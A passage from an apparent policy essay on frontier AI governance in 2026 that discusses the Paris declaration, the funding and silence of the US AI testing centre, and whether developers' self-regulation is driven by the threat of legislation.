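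The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach. One is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would make it a crime for a company to develop a model that does harm if it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Another is to explore limited use protections, which restrict how officials can use what a company voluntarily reports against it. Such protections would help make it less damaging for a company to report a breach than to hide it, an incentive that California's suit against OpenAI does not provide.

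Australia makes up less than 2 percent of the world economy, so a developer that disliked its rules could threaten to leave. The developer would have little reason to leave if the duties closely matched those it already had in Europe. Small countries therefore gain by copying one another's rules, and developers gain too because they can use one set of documents for several regulators.

### The Paris call

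The Paris call of 9 November 2026 is an attempt to connect these layers. In the text, published on Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They also agree to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to set up alerts for serious incidents. Developers promise to have ways of shutting a model down, "including during training and internal use".

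That last promise addresses some of what the EU's law covers least well. But the declaration sets no shared limit on risk, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

The signatories also promise to comply strictly with standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. In France, this would mean the EU's rules. In the United States, no federal authority has set binding safety standards for frontier models, so an American company can keep this promise without doing much.

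Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments have not signed the declaration, but none is known to have publicly refused, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Sources differ on which countries signed. The Prime Minister of Canada named six, while Government.nl also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic report, describes those three as taking part but does not count them among the signatories. They may have signed later, since the declaration stayed open, or the Dutch government may have listed everyone who attended.

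The Arabic report also found no official EU representative among the participants, so the meeting about coordinating AI rules seems to have taken place without the authority whose rules are strongest.

### The US testing centre

Most leading developers are American, so the US government's own testers should be among the most important monitors. They work at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly CAISI. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

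METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models. CAISSI's entire budget would cover 25 such investigations if it spent nothing on salaries. Developers can give testers free access, as OpenAI did for METR, but the testers then depend on the companies they are testing.

The centre also has no permanent head. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute now fills in. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

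Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and attention, but critics fear that officials could also soften or bury its findings to please the industry.

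For the other layers of government, it matters more that CAISI doesn't publish its test results than whom it reports to. California's emergency office and the EU's regulators can't use results they never see. CAISI may be sharing findings privately with developers, which would help fix individual models, but rival developers and the public would still not know whether a model was safe.

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what government testing is for if companies also hire their own evaluators. Ostrom's principle suggests that it is useful because a national centre can run classified tests and use the same methods on every developer. It can also return without a company's invitation if the law gives it access, though CAISI has no such legal right.

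### Threat of law or substitute for law

One common view is that companies regulate themselves seriously only when they expect the government to step in otherwise. The nuclear industry's institute had much more success with Peach Bottom's owner after the regulator shut the plant. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued more generally that a regulator with a severe penalty in reserve can rely mostly on persuasion.

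A more suspicious view is that companies offer self-regulation to forestall a law, and do as little as will satisfy lawmakers.

Suppose a law would cost a developer 20, while a voluntary safety programme would cost 5 and make the law less likely. The developer could save money by adopting the programme if it reduces the chance of the law enough.

| Prospect of a law | Chance without the programme | Chance with the programme | Expected saving |
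|---|---|---|---|
| Almost ruled out | 5% | 0% | 1 |
| Undecided | 60% | 20% | 8 |
| Certain | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The programme is worth its cost only in the middle row, where lawmakers are undecided and the developer's conduct could sway them. The developer runs the programme to avoid the law, so it would prefer an empty programme that cost 2 if that reassured lawmakers just as well. The threat of a law therefore improves safety only if officials can tell a real programme from an empty one, which is another reason why a weak testing centre matters.

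Some evidence from pollution suggests that firms regulate themselves more when they expect stricter laws. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett (2000) found that American firms cut toxic emissions faster in states where more people belonged to environmental groups. The researchers treated high membership as a sign that stricter rules were likely. But firms in those states may also have had customers who cared more about the environment, so the threat of law may not explain the whole difference.

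The events of 2026 fit neither view neatly.

| 2026 | Governments | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| February | Washington had not agreed on federal AI rules | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause |
| June | Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for examining models before release | Anthropic began promoting a framework for AI legislation |
| August | Congress asked about the testing centre's silence | OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face attack |
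| September | The White House backed "self-policing" | OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, and six companies signed the White House Accord |
| October | Trump created a task force to report on AI risks | Anthropic showed lawmakers a draft bill |
| November | Australia announced mandatory rules and California sued OpenAI | OpenAI named four outside assessors and Anthropic paused general releases |

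Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the September policy appears to go in the opposite direction from June's. Federal pressure weakened just as developers were becoming more careful, so it can't explain most of the change. The developers' own accidents better explain the pauses, though states and foreign governments added pressure in the autumn.

The threat of federal law remains. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the Accord legal force. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the task force's charter includes the question of whether developers should have to tell the government about security breaches. But a threat works best when companies know what will trigger it and when. Illinois's audit requirement, which begins in 2028, is a better example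 because developers have about a year to show that they can produce good auditing standards before it takes effect.

Two of the largest developers have asked for legislation, which suggests that developers don't mainly want to avoid law. Anthropic's bill would require testing, public results and routine independent evaluation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reported that the government could also block a release if it found an imminent risk that the model would kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A careful company has good reason to want such a law because it would force rivals to bear the same costs.

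The details also suit Anthropic fairly well. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion resemble those that SB 53 already uses to define a catastrophe, and "imminent" is a demanding test. The power covers only releases, so the government could not have used it to prevent the Hugging Face attack, which happened during internal testing. Still, the bill would give officials a veto they don't have now, and a company that only wanted to look responsible would not offer that much.

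OpenAI's record is more mixed. In March 2025 it asked the White House to relieve developers of state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. A national law could protect the public better than a patchwork of state laws, or it could replace strict state rules with weaker federal ones. If OpenAI accepted a federal law that let states set stricter rules, that would be strong evidence that it wanted more than relief from state laws.

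Other companies fit the suspicious view better. Meta's and Nvidia's chief executives reportedly opposed a joint public-private regulator, and both companies then signed an Accord that has none. The administration has not said how it will monitor compliance, and without a federal inspector, a programme that exists only on paper could be mistaken for a working one.

### Verdict on principle 8

Frontier AI partly meets the principle of nested layers. Europe and California have binding rules that apply to the leading American developers, and the EU can impose fines large enough to hurt them. But the layers are poorly connected. The Frontier Model Forum has no power over its members, the federal government's small testing centre, CAISI, no longer publishes its findings, and nobody is responsible for passing a warning from a developer in California to a victim in another country. No common layer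 can check or punish both American and Chinese developers. Much of the missing work belongs at the federal level. Giving CAISI more money, a legal right of access to models and a duty to publish its findings would help every other layer do its job.
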